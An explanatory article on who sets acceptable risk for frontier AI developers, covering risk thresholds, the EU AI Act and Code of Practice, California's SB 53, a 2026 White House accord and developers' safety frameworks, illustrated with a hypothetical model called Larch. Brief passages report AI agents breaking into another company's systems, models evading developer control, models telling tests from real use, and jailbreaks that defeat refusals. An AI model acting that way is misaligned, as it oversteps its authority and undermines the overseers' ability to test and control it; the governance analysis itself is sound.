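# Risk tolerance for AI developers: who sets acceptable risk, and which risks the law forbids

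## What risk tolerance is and who could set it

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a company, regulator or society is prepared to accept from an activity. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long needed the idea because they cannot rule out harm, so someone has to decide how much risk is too much. It now matters for artificial intelligence too. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build general-purpose models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same skills could also help someone attack a power grid or produce a biological weapon. Developers reduce such risks with safeguards, but no known safeguard removes them entirely. For the most capable models, the developer has mostly decided whether the remaining risk is small enough.

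### Risk and the words around it

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which can be good as well as bad.

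The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people and a one-in-ten yearly chance of one that kills 100 both come to ten expected deaths a year. Many people would accept one and refuse the other, which is a good reason to consider likelihood and severity separately as well. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and look more precise than they are.

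Definitions of risk tolerance differ on whose tolerance they describe. NIST defines it as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. The two can differ greatly, because a company can be ready to bear its own share of a risk that the public would refuse. If a model helps someone cause a blackout, the company may lose customers and face lawsuits, but most of the damage falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and profit from it.

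Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model called Larch estimates that, without safeguards, there is a 5% chance each year that Larch will help a criminal group cut power to a million people. This estimate is the inherent risk. The developer then trains Larch to refuse such requests and monitors accounts for suspicious use, and its estimate falls to 1%. That is the residual risk, the figure to compare with its risk tolerance.

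Acceptance criteria are the rules by which a developer or regulator decides whether the risk remaining after precautions is low enough to go ahead. One such rule is a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which a system must not be built or released. An example is "no more than a 1% chance a year of a blackout affecting a million people". Another rule, familiar in safety engineering, is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Under that rule, a 1% chance might still be too high if a cheap precaution would halve it.

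Some AI developers instead judge marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, every release can appear to add little risk while the total risk climbs.

Larch's developer can't observe a 1% chance of a blackout, but it can test whether Larch finds exploitable flaws in grid-control software. Developers therefore use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. Developers usually publish theirs in a safety framework, a document on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. The stand-in is imperfect because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the ability and how well the targets defend themselves.

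A compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used to train a model, is a cruder stand-in for risk. Compute is easy to measure, but experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risks are unacceptable.

### Where a tolerance applies: training, internal use, release, withdrawal

The developer can't test Larch before training begins, so it has to apply its risk tolerance to a forecast. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the work at this point. The developer sets the tolerance, works out how the model could lead to harm, and uses scaling laws to predict which safeguards the model will need. Scaling laws relate the resources used in training to the model's resulting ability. If the developer predicts that Larch will need safeguards that don't exist yet, it can wait or train a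 smaller model.

Checks can continue during training. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety part, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. They also protect the model against theft throughout training, since it could be stolen before release.

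Next the developer's own staff start using Larch, perhaps to write code and run experiments for its successor. Allowing this is a decision about risk, though it is easy to miss because no customer has access. Larch may now have wide access to the company's systems, and some safeguards designed for customers may be switched off. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make this decision than about how they decide on public releases. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

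The Code covers this stage only in part. Signatories promise to proceed with development, release or use only if they have found the risks acceptable. But the fixed deadline for the first full assessment is when the model goes on the market. Until then, a developer could use Larch internally based on the lighter checks alone, unless those checks showed that a fuller assessment was needed.

At release, the developer compares residual risk with its acceptance criteria. Larch's estimate is 1%, which equals the limit. That probably wouldn't pass under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which requires signatories to leave a safety margin. The margin matters because testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, later improvements may make it more capable, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

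The developer can also choose how to release Larch, not only whether to. It could give access to vetted users only, offer the model to everyone through its own servers, or publish the parameters for anyone to download, and each choice carries a different residual risk. Larch's risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation might each be acceptable on their own while their total exceeds what anyone would accept. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often leave out any rule for this total, or leave it implicit.

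After release, the estimated risk can change even if the tolerance stays the same. Suppose that four months later a researcher publishes a trick that defeats Larch's refusals, and the developer's estimate rises from 1% to 3%. A signatory of the Code would then have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and assess the risk again. The European Commission's text of the AI Act distinguishes withdrawing an AI system, which stops a system in the supply chain from being made available, from recalling it, which means getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. These steps are fairly simple when Larch runs on the developer's own servers. But the developer can't reach copies that people have downloaded, so it has to get the decision right before publishing the parameters.

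### What a release reveals

A developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk even if it has never stated one. Larch and a more capable successor, Larch 2, illustrate the arithmetic most clearly.

| Model | Yearly chance of the blackout without safeguards | Reduction from safeguards | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larch | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| Larch 2, same safeguards | 20% | 80% | 4% |
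| Larch 2, better safeguards | 20% | 95% | 1% |

With a 1% tolerance, Larch 2 needs safeguards that remove 95% of the risk. Campos and colleagues explain that any two of three quantities determine the third: the tolerance, the level of the risk indicator (here, how dangerous the model would be without safeguards) and the required strength of the safeguards. An outsider who knew the last two could therefore work out the tolerance. If the developer publishes no limit and releases Larch 2 with the old safeguards, it has accepted a 4% chance a year. Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers do set their tolerance implicitly in this way, through their choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot work out what it is.

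The 4% is only a lower bound on the developer's risk tolerance, since the developer might still have gone ahead with the release at 10%. The developer may also never have estimated the risk, or may believe there is none. In either case, it has still accepted the risk without knowing how large it is.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers under the EU Code choose for themselves how much risk to accept. It adds that setting their criteria for acceptable risk in advance keeps them from loosening their tolerance when a release decision is due.

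### Three kinds of limit

Some limits apply to the level of risk itself. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Applying such a limit requires a probability estimate that others can trust. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risk thresholds in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as the most direct link to effects on society but hard to use at present, because AI lacks the kind of historical record that aviation regulators use and may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

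Other limits apply to what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. To apply this kind of limit, the developer tests the model's capabilities rather than estimating the probability of harm. A model that crosses the limit might still be released once stronger safeguards are in place. Setting a capability limit still involves risk tolerance, because whoever decides how much help with pathogens is too much is also deciding, explicitly or not, how much risk to accept.

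A prohibited practice, by contrast, is a use or design of AI that a law rules out whatever its benefits or safeguards, subject only to written exceptions. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's four tiers, with prohibited uses at the top and largely unregulated ones at the bottom. Under the Act, for example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Proof that the system had never hurt anyone would not make its use legal. Nobody has to measure the risk in each case, because legislators have already weighed it for all cases. People argue instead about whether a product fits the legal description.

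A model can meet one kind of limit and fail another. Even if Larch stayed under its 1% threshold and below every capability threshold, the law would still forbid its customers from using it to read their employees' moods. Larch 2, with its 4% chance of a blackout, might never be used for a banned practice.

### Who can decide, and what

The developer is the first to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it decides most often. It sees the test results before anyone else. It can set any limit stricter than the law requires, including refusing to build the model, and it can change its limits unless a law or contract prevents it. It cannot legalize what a legislature has banned or hold competitors to its own standard.

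Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, can settle vocabulary and methods so that two companies' risk estimates mean the same thing. They could also recommend a level of risk, though NIST expressly declines to prescribe one for AI. They can't compel anybody on their own, but a standard gains force when a law or a customer's contract adopts it. In the EU, a high-risk system that follows an officially recognised "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

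A regulator can turn a general legal duty into a specific limit, demand evidence and, where the law allows, order a product off the market. In US aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* notes that independent institutions, not manufacturers alone, determine risk tolerance in food safety and pharmaceuticals. But a regulator has only the powers that legislators gave it and depends heavily on what companies disclose. Under the EU Code, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office its report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later.

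A legislature can ban a practice, write a risk limit into law or create a regulator to set one. Within constitutional bounds, its decisions bind every company in its territory. But it cannot examine each new model, and numbers written into a statute quickly become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its developer. In 2025 the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned that this threshold, which once covered a handful of models, might cover hundreds within a few years. The Act allows the Commission to update it.

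Courts usually act last, and only when someone brings a case. A judge can interpret a ban, award damages or order a company to stop. Many legal systems also let courts ask whether a company took an unreasonable risk, meaning one too great in light of its likelihood, its severity and the precautions available. This test limits the level of risk without setting a number, and a company may learn exactly where the limit lay only after the harm. Judges rarely set a general limit in advance. They can, however, look beyond a company's paperwork, because following the EU Code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the AI Act, according to the text in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition.

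## Official documents: how the decision was left to developers

Between January 2023 and September 2026, governments wrote or brokered six texts that bear directly on how much risk an AI developer may accept. None sets a general limit on that risk, though one, the EU's AI Act, bans some practices outright. Each leaves the limit to the developer, either explicitly or by not specifying one. The texts differ more in who may see the developer's limit and what happens to a developer that ignores it.

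### A voluntary guide and a voluntary pledge

The earliest is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI. NIST declined to prescribe a risk tolerance in it. Instead, it tells organisations to follow any criteria for acceptable risk that a law, a regulator or a professional body has already set, and to "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves if there are none. A hospital buying diagnostic software will probably find existing criteria, but the developer of a general-purpose model in 2023 would have found almost none, so it had to write its own.

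The rest of the framework is a method for managing risk once somebody has decided how much is acceptable. Within a company, NIST gives that decision to the "governing authorities", who can set the policies that direct the company's goals, culture and risk tolerance. NIST also expects risk tolerance to vary with an organisation's priorities and resources.

The framework contains something close to a stop rule. If a system presents unacceptable risk, NIST says, development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. Its examples are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risks that "are present". NIST doesn't say how likely a catastrophe has to be before the risk counts as present. Larch's 1% yearly chance of a blackout for a million people might or might not qualify, and Larch's developer would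 decide.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The UK government published the pledge as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and had added more signatories by February 2025. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the risks as those that the company itself deems intolerable.

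That last promise is strong on paper, but its force depends on where the company sets the threshold, and the pledge leaves that largely to the company. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage that lets a company base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors, as long as someone can check whether the model has crossed them. One signatory could write "no more than a 1% chance a year of a major blackout" and another "no model that can break into a power station unaided". Both would have kept their word, and an outsider would struggle to say which had accepted more risk. The companies were supposed to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, but did not need anyone's approval.

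In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. This would include agreeing on when a model's abilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Raman and colleagues add that the EU joined the agreement and that the governments meant to have the thresholds ready for the next summit, in France. To Raman and colleagues, this suggested that regulators wanted to challenge the limits companies had set for themselves. The French summit, in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. Companies had started publishing their own limits, mostly as capability thresholds, and these were the only limits that came out of Seoul.

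### Europe: acceptable to whom?

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its Article 9 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. It doesn't apply to a general-purpose model itself, though it would apply to a hiring tool built on Larch. The provider of the system, usually the company that developed it, must identify and estimate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the ones it can't remove, and give users the information and training they need. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be such that it "is judged to be acceptable".

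That phrase doesn't specify who does the judging. In practice the provider does, because it has a duty to manage risk and certifies its own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. The wording closely follows the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which puts the same duty on manufacturers. But an outside body examines most medical devices above the lowest risk class before they go on sale, whereas hiring software gets no such examination.

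Under the words "technically feasible", a provider can't simply accept a risk that a better design would remove. An earlier, stricter draft required providers to cut risk "as far as possible", which the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised as unworkable. But feasibility determines how much effort a provider must make, not how much risk may remain. Suppose the best feasible hiring tool wrongly rejects one in fifty qualified applicants with a disability. Discrimination law may apply, but Article 9 doesn't specify whether that rate is acceptable.

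The provider's judgement stands unless a national authority later disagrees. The Act lets authorities order a provider to fix or withdraw a system that presents a risk, even if the system complies with every requirement.

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" but gives no test for whether a risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides one for companies that sign it. Most of the large Western developers signed that summer, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

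A signatory of that chapter writes its own acceptance criteria, normally as a series of tiers for each systemic risk, based at least partly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Larch's developer might write:

- Tier 1: the model can find known flaws in grid-control software.
- Tier 2: it can find new flaws with an expert's help.
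- Tier 3: it can carry out a whole intrusion alone.

If Larch is at Tier 2, the developer describes the safeguards that each tier requires and estimates when one of its models will reach Tier 3. It must then justify its claim that releasing Larch at Tier 2, with those safeguards and a safety margin, keeps the risk acceptable.

The Code adds to the Seoul pledge by requiring the signatory to justify its decision about acceptable risk and to give the European Commission's AI Office the full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary. But the Code doesn't define "acceptable", either with a number or in words, so the AI Office's staff have to assess the developer's reasoning largely by the developer's own standards. An earlier draft, from December 2024, would also have let the signatory define the limit. Raman and colleagues quote its request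 that signatories state the conditions under which they would not proceed because safeguards could not keep risk "below an unacceptable level".

The Code is much more specific about who does what inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A signatory must therefore say who owns the risk that Larch causes a blackout, but it can decide for itself how large that risk may be.

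The Act underlies the Code, and the Commission has had powers to enforce this part of the Act since August 2026. It can conduct its own evaluation of a model, require more safeguards if it finds serious cause for concern, and where necessary order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines. So the Commission could overrule a developer's risk tolerance in a particular case without having announced a general limit. A developer would have to guess the Commission's tolerance from earlier cases, of which there are few so far.

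### California: a promise the state can enforce

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets developers set their own risk tolerance but requires them to write it down and penalises them for not keeping to it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations.

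Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must explain, among other things, how the company defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for how severe a harm must be before the law's duties apply, but it doesn't limit how likely such a harm may be. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control.

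Suppose Larch's developer writes in its framework that it will release no Tier 2 model until outside testers have spent a month trying to break its safeguards. Under commercial pressure, it releases Larch after a week of testing. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state would have to show only that the company hadn't followed its framework, not that Larch had hurt anyone or that the release was dangerous. A competitor that released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards and no outside testing would not be in violation on this point if it had never promised such testing in its own framework.

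American regulators have policed online privacy in much the same way for decades. No general federal law limits how much data a website may collect from adults, but if a company breaks its own privacy policy, the Federal Trade Commission can treat that as deceiving its customers.

This method appeals to a government that doesn't know where the limit should be. Officials don't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and a developer can't quietly drop a safeguard when it becomes expensive. The drawback is that specific promises are easier to violate than vague ones, so a company's lawyers will notice that "we will conduct appropriate testing" is safer to publish than "we will test for a month". SB 53 requires the framework to cover a list of topics and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't publish a strict limit purely for show.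 But it can rewrite a limit that has become inconvenient, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. I'd guess that a determined company could loosen its risk tolerance quite far without breaking this law, as long as it did so in public.

New York's legislature tried a different test in 2025. Its RAISE Act, as first passed, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

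### The White House accord

SB 53 has no federal equivalent. Instead, on September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a summer of security failures, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the one-page agreement "deliberately light-touch".

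Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its terms at length. Each company commits to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems
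- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the teams and receives their reports and the auditors'.

The internal team and the external auditor are both to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that the controls work as designed even if the company designed them for a level of risk that most people would refuse. The accord comes closest to setting its own limit in the first layer, where companies undertake to ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". It does not specify how sure a company must be of this before it trains or releases a model.

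The accord has less force than SB 53. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a set of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations", though the text mentions future "laws or regulations". Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

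The White House set deadlines for the commitments after a meeting with the companies on December 3. The companies are to hire their external auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31, 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Reuters reported the same deadlines. If the six companies adopt one common minimum, it would be the nearest thing yet to a shared American standard for frontier developers, but little will have changed if each writes its own. Either way, the standards would apply to internal controls, and a company can meet such standards while accepting almost any level of risk.

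By contrast, a declaration signed in Paris on November 9 commits its signatories to follow official safety standards. Nine governments, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, signed it with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The text published by the Dutch government, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), requires "strict compliance" with standards that competent national authorities have "established or recognized", under those authorities' oversight. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down, including during training and internal use.

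This is the first of these agreements between companies and governments to give national authorities the leading role in standards. It still sets no threshold, and the word "recognized" allows an authority to adopt a standard that the industry wrote. The United States, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

| Text | Who sees the developer's limit | What can follow if the developer ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
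| NIST framework | Nobody has to | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments | The public, with exceptions for sensitive details | Bad publicity |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Authorities, on request | Fines, orders to fix or withdraw the system |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office in full, the public at most in summary | Action by the Commission under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | The public, with some redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
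| White House accord | Auditors and a board committee, probably | No penalty announced |

### Why officials left it to developers

The *International AI Safety Reports*, which governments commission from independent experts, describe this arrangement without endorsing it. The first, in January 2025, observed that AI companies often set their own risk tolerance, though regulation can help by identifying unacceptable risks and prohibiting them. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. It also reported that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. SB 53, for example, made publishing a framework a legal duty but left its contents mostly up to the developer.

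Officials have given some of their reasons in writing. Others have to be inferred from speeches, or from how the laws work.

Poor measurement is the best documented problem. NIST cites a lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. Other difficulties it lists include that laboratory tests may not match what happens in use, and that a model's inner workings may be too opaque to interpret. It adds that its framework may not yet be usable where the difficulties of specifying a risk tolerance remain unresolved. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. In a foreword to the same report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature".

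I think this is a good reason not to write a probability into a statute, but a poor reason to trust the developer's number. If nobody can reliably measure the risk of a blackout, Larch's developer can't either.

Another stated reason for leaving the decision to developers is that AI has many different uses. NIST calls acceptable risk "highly contextual", which is plainly right for a guide that covers everything from film recommendations to medical diagnosis. This reason is weaker for the gravest risks of general-purpose models. For example, the acceptable amount of help with a pathogen is the same whether the customer is a bank or a school.

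Officials have also acknowledged how fast the technology changes. NIST expects tolerances to change as AI systems and norms evolve. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. Duball reports that Speaker Johnson said technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report. Bengio and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as an "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Requiring companies to write their own limits is one way to act early without committing to a number, but in the meantime society bears whatever risk the companies have chosen.

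Officials probably knew less than developers, but this is mostly an inference, since none of the six texts gives it as the reason for leaving the tolerance open. The duties to disclose in SB 53 and the Code make most sense if governments lacked the information, and SB 53's findings refer to making use of industry expertise. Trump came close to saying this after the September meeting, when Duball quotes him telling reporters that it was "very hard" for somebody to come in and "get into these models". Developers also lack some information. NIST points out that they often don't know how people will use their systems, and a government may know far more than an AI company about which criminal groups want to attack a power grid.

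The fear of losing investment, or of falling behind a rival country, appears in the official texts only as a general wish to support innovation. The Paris signatories want an environment "conducive to research, innovation", and the AI Act lists support for innovation among its purposes. Neither text says that a binding risk limit would drive companies away. Politicians have been blunter. Basu reports that Trump vowed on the day of the accord not to "stifle" AI, and Sputnik reports that he says the United States cannot let China take the lead. This fear probably had a strong influence in Washington. It is harder to tell how much it influenced the people who drafted Article 9, because that article borrows so much from older product-safety law, under which manufacturers had judged residual risk long before anyone worried about an AI race.

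Legislators also failed to agree. Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive", and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes and Congress has been unable to pass. Developers may have been left some of their discretion because no one made a decision, rather than because officials chose to trust them.

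## Developers' safety frameworks: what limits they state

Officials left the limit to developers, so the obvious place to look for it is the developers' safety frameworks. Twelve companies have published one since the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve and found that several companies describe the disasters they want to prevent, but none states a disaster's severity together with the probability of it that the company would accept.

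### How the scoring worked

The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, based their criteria on Campos and colleagues' risk management framework. The 65 criteria, each with a checklist, fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. To do well on one risk tolerance criterion, for example, a company must state the most risk it will accept in each area, which for biological weapons might be a number of deaths.

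A framework got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups, and another did it for governance. Two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

The researchers weighted the criteria within each group by how important they judged each one to be, and gave the four groups equal weight. Anthropic had the highest total at 34%, the average of its group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%. OpenAI scored 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

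A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could do much better without inventing anything. On the criteria for analysing and evaluating risk, which include risk tolerance, that company would score only 39%.

### What the frameworks say about tolerance

Nine of the twelve developers scored below 10% on setting a risk tolerance. The exceptions were Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%), which is now SpaceXAI.

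These scores are low mainly because the frameworks leave out likelihood. No company scored above 10% for combining severity with probability. Eight did better at describing in words what they want to avoid, scoring at least 25%. Meta scored highest, at 75%, because it lists catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI names more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

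If Larch's developer adopted OpenAI's definition of severe harm, it could release Larch with either a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten yearly chance of causing such harm without contradicting the definition.

The companies also say almost nothing about how they chose their limits. Nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about their risk tolerance and on justifying departures from industry norms. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums.

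Developers could make up for some of this with precise capability thresholds, but few have. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds, and many rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI is a partial exception. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is reached when a model delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

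A capability threshold can replace a risk threshold only if someone has shown that the safeguards it triggers keep the residual risk low enough. Stelling and colleagues found that no framework shows this. Google DeepMind's came closest, scoring 50%, because it explains why a model at a given capability level needs a given degree of protection against theft.

### What a score can't show

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a company that is careful in practice but writes little down from one that writes an excellent framework and ignores it. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had promised to share its evaluations. An earlier draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. The final version, from August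 2025, omitted the thresholds.

The method also gives a company credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is set at the right level. A developer could earn full marks for a clear limit that is too high for any dangerous model to reach.

The rankings depend heavily on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Those two ratings include safety research and other conduct, whereas Stelling and colleagues counted only promises in the frameworks. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. None of this affects the finding about likelihood, which requires much less judgement than a percentage score.

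### Five developers compared

Anthropic's row below describes its 2026 policy. The other rows describe the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, mostly from 2025, and the companies may have changed the wording since.

| Developer | Nearest thing to a tolerance | Who may accept the risk | Can a rival's conduct relax the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, plus a published judgement of how high the risk is | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, since it no longer promises to pause alone |
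| OpenAI | A definition of severe harm, without a probability | Company leadership, though a board committee can reverse it | Yes, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels that bring "heightened risk of severe harm" | Corporate governance bodies | Possibly |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes its models must not "uniquely enable" | A leadership team | In effect, yes |
| SpaceXAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | Unclear | No explicit clause, but much discretion |

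OpenAI has the most elaborate procedure for accepting a risk. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can overturn the decision. At Anthropic, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receives regular briefings. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it approves the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). At all five companies, people inside the company or on bodies it set up make the final decision.

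Google DeepMind attaches no acceptance criteria to its capability levels for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It calls these levels "exploratory".

The companies differ most in how their commitments depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

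Meta's strictest limit has a similar effect because it depends on whether Meta's model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a competitor's model already lets a criminal carry out that attack, the limit may not apply. SpaceXAI promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it free to decide what would justify the risks.

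### Marginal risk

These clauses judge a developer by the risk it adds rather than by the total risk. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival had already created the danger with weaker safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution would then be small.

The idea behind this is sensible, because if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects few people and denies the public any benefit from it. The comparison becomes a problem when the baseline includes the industry's own earlier releases.

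Suppose models already on the market create a 1% annual chance of a major blackout. Two developers take turns releasing new models, and each follows the rule that a release may add at most half a percentage point to the existing risk.

| Release | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Rise over the latest baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First developer's model | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
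| Rival's model | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| First developer's next model | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Rival's next model | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

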